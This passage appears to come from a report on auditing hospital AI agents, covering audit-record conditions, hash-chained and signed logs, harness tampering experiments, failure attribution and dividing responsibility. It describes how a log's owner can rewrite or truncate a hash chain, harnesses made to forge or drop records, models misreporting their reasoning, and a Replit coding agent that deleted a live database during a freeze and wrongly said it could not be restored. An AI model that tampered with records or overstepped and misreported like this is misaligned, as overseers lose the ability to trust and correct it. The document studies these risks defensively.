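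To compare two versions, the hospital can run both on the same 300 cases and look at the cases where the results differ. It should first run the old version twice. If the two old runs disagree on 10 cases, a new version that disagrees with the old one on 12 may be no different. If the new version fails 15 cases that the old one passed and passes two that the old one failed, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

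The hospital should save each approved configuration as a complete set and restore the whole set when a change goes wrong. If it restores only the medication skill, last month's version may never have run with this month's model. The clinical guidelines should not be rolled back because they have to stay current, so after any return to an older configuration, the hospital should rerun the dosing cases before the next discharge.

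## Keeping a record that can be audited

Tests won't catch every fault, so the hospital will eventually have to investigate a discharge that went wrong. Suppose the patient from the first chapter comes back after three weeks with a serious bleed, still taking the blood thinner that doctors had stopped. The agents that prepared the discharge stopped when the run ended, and the doctor who approved the medication list has approved hundreds since, so the hospital's board has to rely on the audit record, the evidence preserved from the run.

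### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that this evidence must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. Each condition concerns a different question and has two metrics.

| Condition | Auditor's question | Main metric | Further metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record | Share of the necessary fields present in each recorded action |
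| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record | Length of the missing phases, in steps or time |
| Checkable policies | Can the auditor decide whether the system complied? | Share of rules that are decidable | Time from a violation until the record reveals it |
| Attributable responsibility | Who was responsible? | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain back to the principal | Average length of the chain |
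| Intact evidence | Can the auditor trust the record? | Level of protection, from 0 to 3 | Time needed to verify it |

A record can score well on one metric and badly on a related one. For example, a log that lists every database query but not what the agent asked for or received contains all the actions but almost none of the fields. Ordinary logs also often leave out phases such as refusals, retries and approvals.

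Nian and colleagues argue that all five conditions are necessary, because each can fail while the others hold. They don't prove that the five are sufficient or say how high a hospital's scores should be, and they haven't yet audited a deployed system from start to finish, so for now the conditions work better as a checklist than as a pass mark.

### How one missing field can defeat a rule

An auditor who checks a rule against a record can find that the system complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. Nian and colleagues' main proposition is that a rule is undecidable if it depends on a field that no relevant entry contains.

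A hospital may require a doctor to approve each medication list before software writes it into the patient's record. If the log holds the list, the time of approval and the time of writing, but not the approver, an auditor cannot tell from it whether the hospital followed the rule. The log would be the same whether a doctor approved the list at 10:02 or a ward clerk whose account wrongly had approval rights did so. More entries with the same fields wouldn't help. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses the same kind of argument to prove when an auditor cannot confirm a claim.

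The proposition is a little too strong. An auditor can never confirm compliance when a field is missing, but can still detect some violations. For example, if the log shows that software wrote the list at 10:02 and someone approved it at 10:05, the hospital broke the rule no matter who approved it.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with existing logs. They replayed recorded agent runs through software that checks rules such as "no irreversible action without an earlier approval". None of the 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, a security benchmark, contained an explicit approval, and none of the three collections they examined had timestamps. The software counted a missing approval as a violation, so it flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, in which an agent had only done something it was supposed to do, such as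 send an email. An auditor who counted the hospital's missing approver as a violation would accuse doctors who had checked every list.

Adding an approval field to AgentDojo wouldn't have fixed this, because its users give one instruction at the start and never get a chance to approve anything. In a customer service benchmark whose rules require agents to ask first, the user gave permission before the agent made a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. The hospital therefore needs both an approval step and a place to record the approval.

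### A record for one discharge

Suppose the discharge involved 12 actions that matter for the hospital's rules. The entry for the medication agent's proposed list might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run, action and time | Run 4471, action 7, 12 May, 09:58:14 |
| Parent action | Action 4, the orchestrator's assignment |
| Input | Action 3, the record-reading agent's summary |
| Agent instance | Medication agent, copy 4471-M |
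| Principal | The nurse who started the discharge |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version; instructions, version 12 |
| Skill | Medication skill 2.3 |
| Documents retrieved | Apixaban dosing guideline, 2026 version |
| Policy decision | Held for a doctor under rule 8, version 3 |
| Approval | The doctor's identity, 10:02:40, and a hash of the approved list |
| Result | Software wrote the same list into the patient's record at 10:02:41 |

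From this entry, the board can see that the medication agent relied on the summary and never opened the drug chart. It can then check action 3, where the day-three note is missing from the list of opened notes. However, as Xia and colleagues point out, the skill field doesn't show that the skill caused the result.

The software should write each entry when the event happens, as *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) recommends, instead of reconstructing it at the end of the run. If a run crashes halfway, the software may never reconstruct the entries, and that run may be the one the auditor most needs to understand.

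The approval needs particular care because an agent that records its own approvals could record one that no doctor gave. Zhao distinguishes between a confirmation logged by an agent's own interface and a permission issued by a separate server for specific content. The hash ties the approval to one exact list, so nobody can later use it to justify a different list.

### Scoring the run

Suppose the retrieval software's own counter shows that the medication agent searched the guidelines, but the audit record has no entry for the search. The other 11 actions are there. The hospital checks five rules:

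| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A doctor approved the list before software wrote it | Complied |
| The medication agent used an approved skill version | Complied |
| The dose came from the guideline in force | Undecidable |
| The letter listed the same drugs as the approved list | Complied |
| The appointment was within two weeks of discharge | Complied |

The two main scores are:

action coverage = 11 ÷ 12 = 92%

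decidable rules = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

If nine of the 11 entries are complete and the other two contain half their necessary fields, average completeness is (9 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 11, or 91%. If the auditor can trace nine actions back to the nurse, attribution is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, because this metric counts the unlogged action as a failure. Phase coverage could still be 100%, since other entries show that the agent drafted a list.

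A score of 92% can hide a serious gap because it gives every action the same weight. If a logging fault drops the guideline search from every run, coverage stays at 92%, but the hospital can't tell whether the dosing rule was followed for any of its 200 patients a day. The hospital also can't get the total of 12 actions from the log, because the log leaves out the missing ones.

### Append-only, chained and signed records

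At level 0 of Nian and colleagues' scale, the record is an ordinary database table that an administrator can edit without leaving a trace.

Append-only storage, at level 1, lets users add entries but not change or delete them. If it works as intended, the entries remain in their original order. But whoever runs the storage may be able to turn this restriction off, and the entries wouldn't show that it had been turned off.

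A hash chain, at level 2, makes changes visible. A hash is a checksum like the one the hospital stores for each skill, and each entry's hash also depends on the one before:

hash of entry 7 = H(hash of entry 6, contents of entry 7)

If someone changes "continue" to "stop" in entry 7 after the patient's bleed, the entry's stored hash no longer matches its contents. If that person also replaces the hash, entry 8 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) also numbers the entries, so its check can distinguish a missing entry from an altered one.

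However, a person who controls the whole log can alter entry 7 and recompute all the later hashes. Cutting off the last few entries also leaves a valid, shorter chain. To detect either, the hospital needs a copy of a later hash that this person can't change. It could send the day's last hash to an outside timestamping service every night without revealing anything about patients. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that an append-only log in the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator.

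At level 3 (signed records), the logging software signs entries with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key's holder signed exactly this content. A court could check the record without trusting the hospital's database, but it would still have to trust the key's holder, who could sign a rewritten log. Signing a previously unprotected record also can't rule out changes made before the signature was added. Aegis, the policy gate described in the chapter on identities, chains and signs its entries.

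### Why an intact log can still be false

None of these protections shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every event. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes an elaborate system of this kind and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

The software that runs an agent, known as its harness, normally also writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a hash chain on one coding agent's harness that had been made to write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain still verified correctly all 28 times.

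The SWE-agent harness also lost information without any interference. When a model requested several tools in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs, and the remaining entries looked complete.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. In another test, groups of three people judged records by majority vote and caught only 37% of the altered ones. One language model caught 85%, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered records.

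Dai and colleagues had much better results with a second record that the harness couldn't write to. It captured the messages between harness and model, along with the programs started and files changed. Software compared the two records in both directions. With the comparison rules fixed beforehand, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about added or changed text in 84 unaltered records. The records came from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so a hospital shouldn't expect the same rates. The second record can show that a model produced a statement, but not that the statement was correct.

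A hospital already has several systems that could provide a second record of what its agents do. The patient record system can log every note an agent opens, the mail gateway every letter, and the calendar every booking. If the gateway delivered 200 letters yesterday and the agents' log contains 199, someone has to find the letter that wasn't logged.

Zhao shows how to use such records to check a general claim, such as "a doctor approves every medication list". The hospital first has to specify the version of the policy, the period, the records that would settle the claim and who writes each of them. In May, the claim would cover 6,200 lists. A single list with no approval in a complete approval log refutes it. Confirming it is much harder, because the hospital has to match all 6,200 lists to approvals and show that no list could have entered a patient's record unseen. If the approval log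 for one hour is lost, the hospital can't determine whether the lists from that hour were approved, and the loss is a separate failure of record-keeping. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the doctors had understood what they approved.

### The scan of six open-source projects

There is little direct evidence on how many agent systems meet the five conditions. Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source projects, including SWE-agent. Their scanner reported 617 security findings. It rated 269 of these as critical and placed 134 of the 617 in its highest confidence tier. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that systems with such weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence.

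Nian and colleagues, who developed the scanner, describe its 617 findings as indirect evidence about auditability. That's plausible in some cases, since an attacker who can run commands may be able to edit the log. But the scanner examined the security of the code, not the records the code produces. A project could have insecure tools and still keep an excellent log, or check every input and log nothing. Some of the findings may also be false alarms. When a later version of the scanner examined the AI assistant OpenClaw, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

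Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. They used a language model to judge this from the source code, and a model from another company gave the same result for 15 of the 16.

### Recording what passes between steps

Many logs cover only an agent's tool calls. Suppose the record-reading agent did open the note from day three, but the harness later summarised what it had read to save space, and the summary left out the stopped drug. A log of tool calls would show that the agent opened the right note, but not that the summary left out the drug.

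*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a log entry for every transfer of information inside the harness. It distinguishes eight kinds of transfer, including reading a document, shortening the history, saving to memory, acting and delegating. Each entry records what went in, what came out, where the information came from and which checks the harness ran. The paper cites a test in which shortened histories kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

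A test compared this approach with a log of tool calls and with traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software. The test included 120 harmless runs and 120 with planted faults.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
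| All transfers, simple checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| All transfers, with checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The researchers planted the faults in the transfers that their own records cover, so the test's design partly explains the high scores. Faults nobody anticipated would probably be harder to find. The results from removing fields are more useful. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%, the largest drop from removing any one group of fields. The "input" field in the hospital's schema therefore deserves priority.

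Keeping this kind of record takes little computing time or storage. The simple checks took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds per transfer, and an entry averaged 524 bytes. If each discharge involved 100 transfers, the hospital would store about 10 megabytes of entries a day, plus the documents they point to.

Standards for these records are still in draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes an international standard with general requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. By September 2026 the standard had reached the final-draft stage, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. According to the German engineering association VDE, the European draft also covers how to decide which events to log.

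A draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, is more specific to agents. Its minimum fields include the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the authorisation decision and the time, but it leaves the format open. Zhao notes that it also doesn't require the details of the action, such as a letter's recipient, so a hospital could meet the minimum and still be unable to show where a letter went. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* are still marked as in development. Shah and Kathrotia find that such traces include times and tool calls but not how trustworthy the sources were or what a summary left out. The hospital will have to write its own schema for now and can convert the entries when a standard is ready.

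### Full records and patients' privacy

A complete audit record contains copies of patients' medical details, which engineers and auditors may read. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between auditing and privacy but don't resolve it. Recording less would protect patients' privacy, but each omitted field may make it impossible to tell whether a rule was followed.

The hospital can start by separating the structure of a run from its text. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as keyed hashes and keeping the full text in a restricted or encrypted store. The hashes need a key because anyone could reverse an ordinary hash of a ten-digit patient number by trying every possible number. Document titles need the same treatment, because anyone who sees the entry "psychiatric note, access refused" can learn, without reading the note, that the patient has seen a psychiatrist.

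Access can then depend on the reader's purpose. Someone checking whether the booking agent exceeded its permissions needs times and decisions but not diagnoses. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents by default and can disclose a single event without opening the rest, so an investigator could read the text of run 4471 without seeing any other patient's. The hospital should also log who reads the audit record, and the people who run the agents shouldn't be able to delete entries.

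Deleting an old entry from a hash chain looks like tampering. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) offers a choice between keeping the proofs for deleted entries and accepting a date before which nobody can verify the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids the problem by computing each entry's hash from a digest of the text instead of the text itself. It can then erase the text, keep the digest and add an entry recording the erasure, so the chain remains verifiable and the decision provable.

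Suppose the hospital erases the text after six months and keeps the rest for eight years. (These periods are invented, and the law sets some minimums.) The patient with the bleed complains after three weeks, so the full record is still available. If the complaint came after eight months, the board could still establish who approved the list and which skill version the agent used, but could no longer compare the letter with the list. If the family doctor kept the letter, its digest would show whether that copy is the one the hospital sent. Once a complaint arrives, the hospital has to suspend deletion for that run. It also needs to keep the source of anything an agent saved to long-term memory for as long as the memory lasts.

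### What an agent's stated reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the hospital can store that text too. Suppose the medication agent wrote: "The admission note confirms apixaban. I checked the drug chart and found no changes, so the drug continues." An investigator could use this to decide where to look, and could test the claim about the chart against the record. The record contains no request for the chart, so the agent didn't check it.

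The causal claim in the word "so" is harder to verify, because the explanation is more output from the same model and is not guaranteed to describe the process that produced the decision. The model might have continued the drug because most patients with atrial fibrillation take such a drug, then written a reason that sounds appropriate. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they have the harness write the audit entries.

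Readers easily forget the difference between an agent's stated reasoning and evidence that other software recorded. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to label which of their citations rested on something other than the agent's own words. The models overstated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points. The hospital should therefore label stated reasoning as the agent's own account and store it separately from that evidence.

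If an agent's stated reason for continuing apixaban is the admission note, an investigator can partly test that explanation by rerunning the case without the note. If the agent continues the drug anyway, the note wasn't necessary for the decision and the explanation is doubtful. If the agent drops the drug, the note mattered, though perhaps not in the way the agent described. As in testing, the investigator needs to run each version more than once.

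## Investigating a failure and deciding who is responsible

Once the hospital has a trustworthy record, it can find out why a discharge went wrong and who should answer for it. Suppose a patient with an irregular heartbeat takes the blood thinner apixaban to prevent strokes. Doctors pause it for a procedure and restart it two days later, but the discharge letter omits it. The family doctor doesn't renew the prescription, the tablets run out, and the patient has a stroke four weeks after going home.

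### From the first alarm to the final report

The hospital first has to protect other patients. The list the doctor approved includes apixaban, so the fault probably lies between the list and the letter. The pharmacist on duty suspends the letter-writing agent, and staff write the day's letters by hand from the approved lists.

The hospital preserves the evidence before anyone repairs anything. It suspends deletion of the run's data, copies the audit record, and saves the exact model version, instructions, skills and documents that the agents used. An engineer who corrects a skill before this is done may make the fault impossible to reproduce. Vendors also withdraw old models, so the investigators can't wait months to run their experiments.

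They then rebuild the sequence, using systems that the agents can't edit wherever possible:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12 | The record-reading agent reports that doctors paused apixaban on day 2 and restarted it on day 4 | Audit record, confirmed by the drug chart |
| 10:14 | The medication agent lists apixaban with the status "restart" | Audit record |
| 10:21 | A doctor approves the list | Approval server |
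| 10:23 | The letter-writing agent drafts a letter without apixaban | Audit record |
| 10:24 | Software compares the letter with the list and reports no difference | Policy gate's log |
| 12:24 | The letter goes to the family doctor | Mail gateway |

An update two days before this discharge added the "restart" status to the medication skill, which had previously used only "start", "continue" and "stop". The letter skill still has headings for only those three. This would explain the omission, but the order of events alone can't confirm it.

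To test the explanation, the investigators replay the letter-writing step in a closed environment, changing one thing at a time. They run each version 20 times:

| What they change | Letters that omit apixaban |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 of 20 |
| The drug's status, from "restart" to "continue" | 0 of 20 |
| The letter skill, which gains a heading for restarted drugs | 0 of 20 |
| The patient summary, which they shorten | 12 of 20 |

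Seven of the 20 unchanged replays included apixaban, so a single letter that included it after a change would be weak evidence that the change worked. Even if none of 20 replays omitted it, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. But the results strongly suggest that the mismatch between the two skills caused the omission and that the length of the summary contributed little.

Next, the investigators ask why nothing caught the error. The software that compares letters with lists checked only drugs marked "start" or "continue", so it ignored this one. The hospital had retested the system after the update, but none of the 40 test patients had a restarted drug. The doctor had approved the list but never saw the letter. The letter waited in the outbox for two hours, but staff check only five such letters a day.

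The last stage is to repair the damage and report on it. Cranefield and Oren describe four remedies from research on public services: correcting the error, sanctioning those responsible, paying compensation, and guaranteeing that the failure won't happen again. Correcting the error is the most urgent here. In the 30 days since the update, the hospital has discharged 6,000 patients, and a search finds that 120 of them had a drug restarted. For 78 of them, the letter leaves out the drug, so staff have 77 other patients to telephone.

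To prevent a repeat, the hospital adds the missing heading and tells the letter-writing agent to stop when it finds an unknown status. It also makes the comparison cover every drug, adds restarted drugs to the test cases, and retests the whole system before release. The report to the patient and the board should explain all this and what the investigation couldn't establish. The letter omitted the drug, but some people have strokes while taking apixaban, so nobody can be certain that the omission caused this patient's stroke.

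This case was fairly easy because the record was complete and the chain was short. Other investigations stall because the record has gaps, the decisive step is hard to find, or there was no decisive step.

### When the record is incomplete

If the logs are missing, the text may still contain evidence of who wrote it. Nian and colleagues tested a method called implicit execution tracing, which slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, leaving a statistical pattern across many words. An auditor with the keys can use this pattern to work out which agent probably wrote each passage of a finished document and find where one agent's text ends and the next begins.

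In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identities, its accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. A result at that level is very weak evidence against any particular agent. If accuracy here means the share of correct attributions, picking at random among four agents would do about as well.

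The hospital would also need to set this up before the failure, because nobody can add the pattern to a letter that has already gone out. The method traces only the words an agent wrote, so it can't find the source of an omission, such as a missing drug. It also can't show whether the agents followed policy, so it can't replace the audit record described in the previous chapter.

### When the decisive step is hard to find

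Finding the step that caused a failure can take a long time even with a complete log, so researchers have tried to automate the search. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first large test of this, called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were answering research questions, often with web searches. Three experts spent about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each one.

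They defined an error as decisive if correcting it, and adjusting what followed, would have turned the failure into a success. If there were several such errors, they chose the earliest. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

Language models did much worse than the experts. Their best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for naming the step that caused it. On Magentic-One, a hand-built system with longer logs, the best accuracy for naming the step was under 9%.

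Newer methods, such as *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), do better. *BLADE* uses a model to estimate which earlier steps each step relied on. The model then checks whether the receiving agent in each of the most important handoffs used the information faithfully, misread it, passed on an existing error or repaired one. Finally, it reads the whole run together with these findings and names the decisive step. In one of the paper's examples, a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart, but the next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy. The wrong answer should therefore be traced to that agent rather than to the program.

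| Test | Kind of failure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results in 2025 | Natural | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Guo and colleagues, automatically generated systems | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, Magentic-One | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, Magentic-One | Injected | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Guo and colleagues, DyLAN (agents that debate) | Injected | 59.2% | 56.6% |
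| Guo and colleagues, MetaGPT (agents in a fixed sequence) | Injected | 65.4% | 65.4% |

Checking the handoffs raised step accuracy by only 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over tracing dependencies alone. Just by reading each log in one go, the same model got 50.0% and 24.1% of the steps right on the two sets of natural failures, so most of the improvement since 2025 probably comes from better models.

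The two Magentic-One rows are the most important for a hospital. On the same system, the method found 81% of the errors researchers had planted but only 31% of those that arose naturally. The tasks differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but planted errors seem to be much easier to find.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that planted errors can sometimes be located without reading the agent's reasoning. The errors come from Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes as 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. In 310 of the 311 runs from one of its systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step. Picking the last step with any written reasoning would therefore find the error in 99.7% of those runs. GPT-4.1, which read the runs, scored 58.8%.

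Models trained on these labels learned the shortcut. They scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Models not trained on the labels lost at most 9 points. In a second collection, a simple word-based classifier scored 65.7% on planted errors, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1. On natural errors, the classifier scored 20.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.5%. Before buying an attribution tool, a hospital should test it on failures that its own staff have already investigated.

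Replay offers a more direct test than reading logs, because it shows what happens when an agent continues from a given point. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied it to a single agent that fixes software bugs. They restarted the agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs and counted how often it then succeeded. If V(t) is the chance of success after step t, the damage done by that step is:

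drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before a file search, but in none of 32 restarts from just after it. The search had led the agent to the wrong part of the code, but no errors were visible until later.

The researchers also had four leading models read the 47 failed runs and name the first mistake in each. Only 7 of the 188 answers matched the step with the largest measured drop in the agent's chance of success. The researchers tested 95 of the steps the models named and found no drop at 64 of them. The two newest models reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

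These figures slightly understate the models' accuracy, because replay is imprecise too. In simulations, the full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time. With as few as 16 restarts on each side of a step, it could also easily miss a small drop.

Replay also took an average of 331 restarts per failure, and about a quarter of the runs couldn't be reproduced. Replay should be easier for the hospital because its runs have only five steps and the test for success is simply whether the letter includes apixaban. But the hospital can't replay the doctor's part, because the doctor now knows how the case ended.

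### When no single step caused the harm

In 30 of the 47 failures that Shen and colleagues studied, the chance of success fell over many steps, and no single step accounted for even half of the loss. Naming one decisive step in such a run would misrepresent a gradual decline. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels a set of contributing steps instead, which is a better format for a hospital's report. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures have more than one acceptable answer even in Who&When Pro, where each run has one planted error.

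The attack on Hugging Face, described in the chapter on identities, is an extreme case, since removing any one of the roughly 700 agents would probably have changed very little. It is more useful to ask how agents that were meant to be isolated could communicate and how they got working credentials.

The missing apixaban is a milder case of this problem, since either of two changes would have prevented it. An investigator who chose the earlier change would blame the medication agent for writing "restart", even though that was accurate. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by counting only mistakes, but replay can't identify mistakes, so someone has to decide what each agent and each person should have done.

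### Asking the agents who was responsible

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on agents' own accounts of who was responsible for a failure. The researchers paired 800 agents, all using Llama 3.3 70B, for a game that people had played earlier. Each agent chose how far to venture towards a larger reward, at a greater risk of losing to a predator, and the pair's position was the midpoint of the two choices. After each round, both agents divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partner.

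Human players who gave more weight to their partner's interests also divided credit and blame less selfishly. Among agents this link was weak, and it disappeared (correlation −0.04) once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. The researchers could therefore infer almost nothing about how an agent had treated its partner from how it divided credit and blame.

However, agents did take more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice, much as people do. The study also tested only one older model, in an artificial game. Its findings are still a good reason not to settle a dispute between the medication agent and the letter-writing agent by asking each how much it is to blame.

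Agents can also give wrong information about damage they have caused. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

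### Why the cause does not settle responsibility

The letter-writing agent left out the drug, but it can't be held accountable for that. The owner of the medication skill also caused the omission in a sense, since it wouldn't have happened without the new status, but adding an accurate status was sensible. The system owner did nothing during the run but may have the most to explain, because the system went live with a check that ignored restarted drugs.

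A replay shows what would have changed the outcome. Responsibility also depends on who had a duty to prevent the failure, and whether they had the information, time and authority to do so. Several people each made a small and understandable contribution, and none of them alone seems to deserve the blame for a stroke. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, introduced in the first chapter.

Blame may then fall on whoever is nearest to the failure. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which public attention focused more on the pilots' errors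 than on the automation that had shaped them.

In the hospital, the doctor is most likely to be blamed, because the doctor's name is on the letter and the log shows an approval at 10:21. But the doctor approved a correct list, and the hospital had designed the process so that no doctor would read the letter. Blaming the doctor would be unfair and would leave the faulty check in place.

### Dividing the duties in advance

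The hospital can reduce the problem by agreeing on everyone's duties before anything goes wrong. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish the providers of a model, the integrators who build a system around it, the deployers who put it to work, and the overseers. A hospital that builds its own discharge system is both integrator and deployer, so it needs to divide those duties further:

| Role | Duty agreed in advance | What the investigation found | What they answer for |
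|---|---|---|---|
| System owner | Approve each configuration, test the whole system after changes and keep its checks working | The tests had no restarted drugs, and the comparison ignored them | The failure as a whole, and these two gaps in particular |
| Medication skill owner | Warn the owners of dependent skills before changing the output | The owner introduced "restart" without warning anyone | The missing warning |
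| Letter skill owner | Make the skill stop at any value it doesn't recognise | The skill had no such instruction | The missing instruction |
| Data owner | Keep the records and guidelines correct and current | The drug chart was right | Nothing in this case |
| Reviewer (the doctor) | Check the medication list against the evidence | The list was right, and the doctor never saw the letter | Nothing in this case |
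| Model vendor | Supply the agreed version, announce changes and help investigators | The version hadn't changed | Cooperation with the investigation |

The system owner answers to the board for the whole failure, even though two other people also neglected a duty. This prevents each of them from blaming the others. The skill owners still have to explain their own part in the failure.

The division of responsibility between the skill owner and the data owner needs particular care. *TRACE* (2026), which traces failures to the material that agents read, includes a test in which a payment skill sends invoices under $50,000 by the ordinary route. The company's current policy sets the limit at $25,000, so a $45,000 invoice skips the purchasing department's review. Naming the agent that misdirected the invoice would be useless, since it followed its instructions. The skill's owner should have updated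 the limit, but can do so only if someone announces the new policy. The hospital could make the data owner responsible for announcing each policy change and the skill owner responsible for acting on it within a week.

Every duty has to come with the authority to carry it out. A system owner who can't delay a release shouldn't be held responsible for releasing too early. Harsh penalties can also backfire. Cranefield and Oren cite research in which people who expected to be held accountable became more cautious about change and took fewer risks. A skill owner who fears punishment may delay an update that patients need, or not report a near miss.

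### A theorem on the limits of accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that planning of this kind can't always work. They prove, within a mathematical model, that some groups of people and agents have no acceptable division of responsibility at all. The model divides responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, which both people and agents can hold, and sets four conditions:

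- Everyone with a share must have contributed causally to the outcome.
- Nobody's share can be larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- At least one share must exceed some minimum.
- The shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and agents influence one another, such as a doctor who corrects a draft and an agent that revises it. It measures an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The model also assumes that each agent's behaviour combines a human-aligned part and an autonomous part, that people can foresee an outcome if and only if they can influence it, and that the loop settles into one stable state.

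Suppose a loop has n members, and its least autonomous agent scores a. Some outcomes depend only on the loop's members, so only they can have a share. According to the model, none of them can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − a. The shares therefore total at most n × (1 − a), which is less than 100% whenever:

a > 1 − 1/n

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If a is 0.7, the shares total at most 3 × 0.3, or 90%, and the remaining 10% belongs to nobody. More auditing doesn't help unless it also reduces the agents' autonomy.

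Tibebu and Shemtaga's clinical example is far below the threshold, at 0.175, and their financial trading example is just below it, at 0.621. They also simulated 3,000 groups, all of which behaved as the theorem predicts. They acknowledge that the simulations confirm the model is consistent but don't show that it describes real institutions.

A hospital can design its system so that several of the theorem's assumptions don't hold. If doctors correct the medication list themselves instead of sending it back to the agent, there is no loop of people and agents, and the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the agents are. But this gives the doctors more work. The hospital can also keep the loop and lower the agents' autonomy, for example with a policy gate that blocks any list a doctor hasn't approved. A loop of one doctor and one agent has a threshold of 0.5, and an agent that rarely acts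 without approval will stay well below it.

The hospital should also reject the second condition, which is much stricter than the ordinary idea that people answer only for what they could foresee. Suppose everyone involved knows that one letter in 100 omits a drug. Each person could foresee an omission in a given letter with a probability of 1%, so under this condition each could bear at most 1% of the responsibility. Assigning full responsibility would take 100 people, even in a hospital with no AI. A fairer standard is whether a careful person would have expected this kind of harm and guarded against it.

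Finally, the hospital can answer as an organisation instead of dividing all the responsibility among individuals. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have contributed to the outcome. Their way of dividing responsibility causes problems even below the threshold. The loop in their clinical example has one physician and two AI agents, and the physician's share can't exceed 82.5%. At least 17.5% must therefore go to software, which can't be held accountable.

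Tibebu and Shemtaga would object that naming one overseer in advance may assign responsibility to someone who neither caused nor foresaw the harm. This objection is weak if the system owner chose the configuration, saw the test results and could have switched the system off, but strong if the owner had only the title, because the hospital would then have created another crumple zone.

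## Meeting the duties set by law and regulators

The system owner answers to the hospital's board, but courts and regulators can also hold the hospital accountable under their own rules about who is responsible. The EU has some of the most detailed rules, some of which took their present form only in July 2026.

### Which rules are binding

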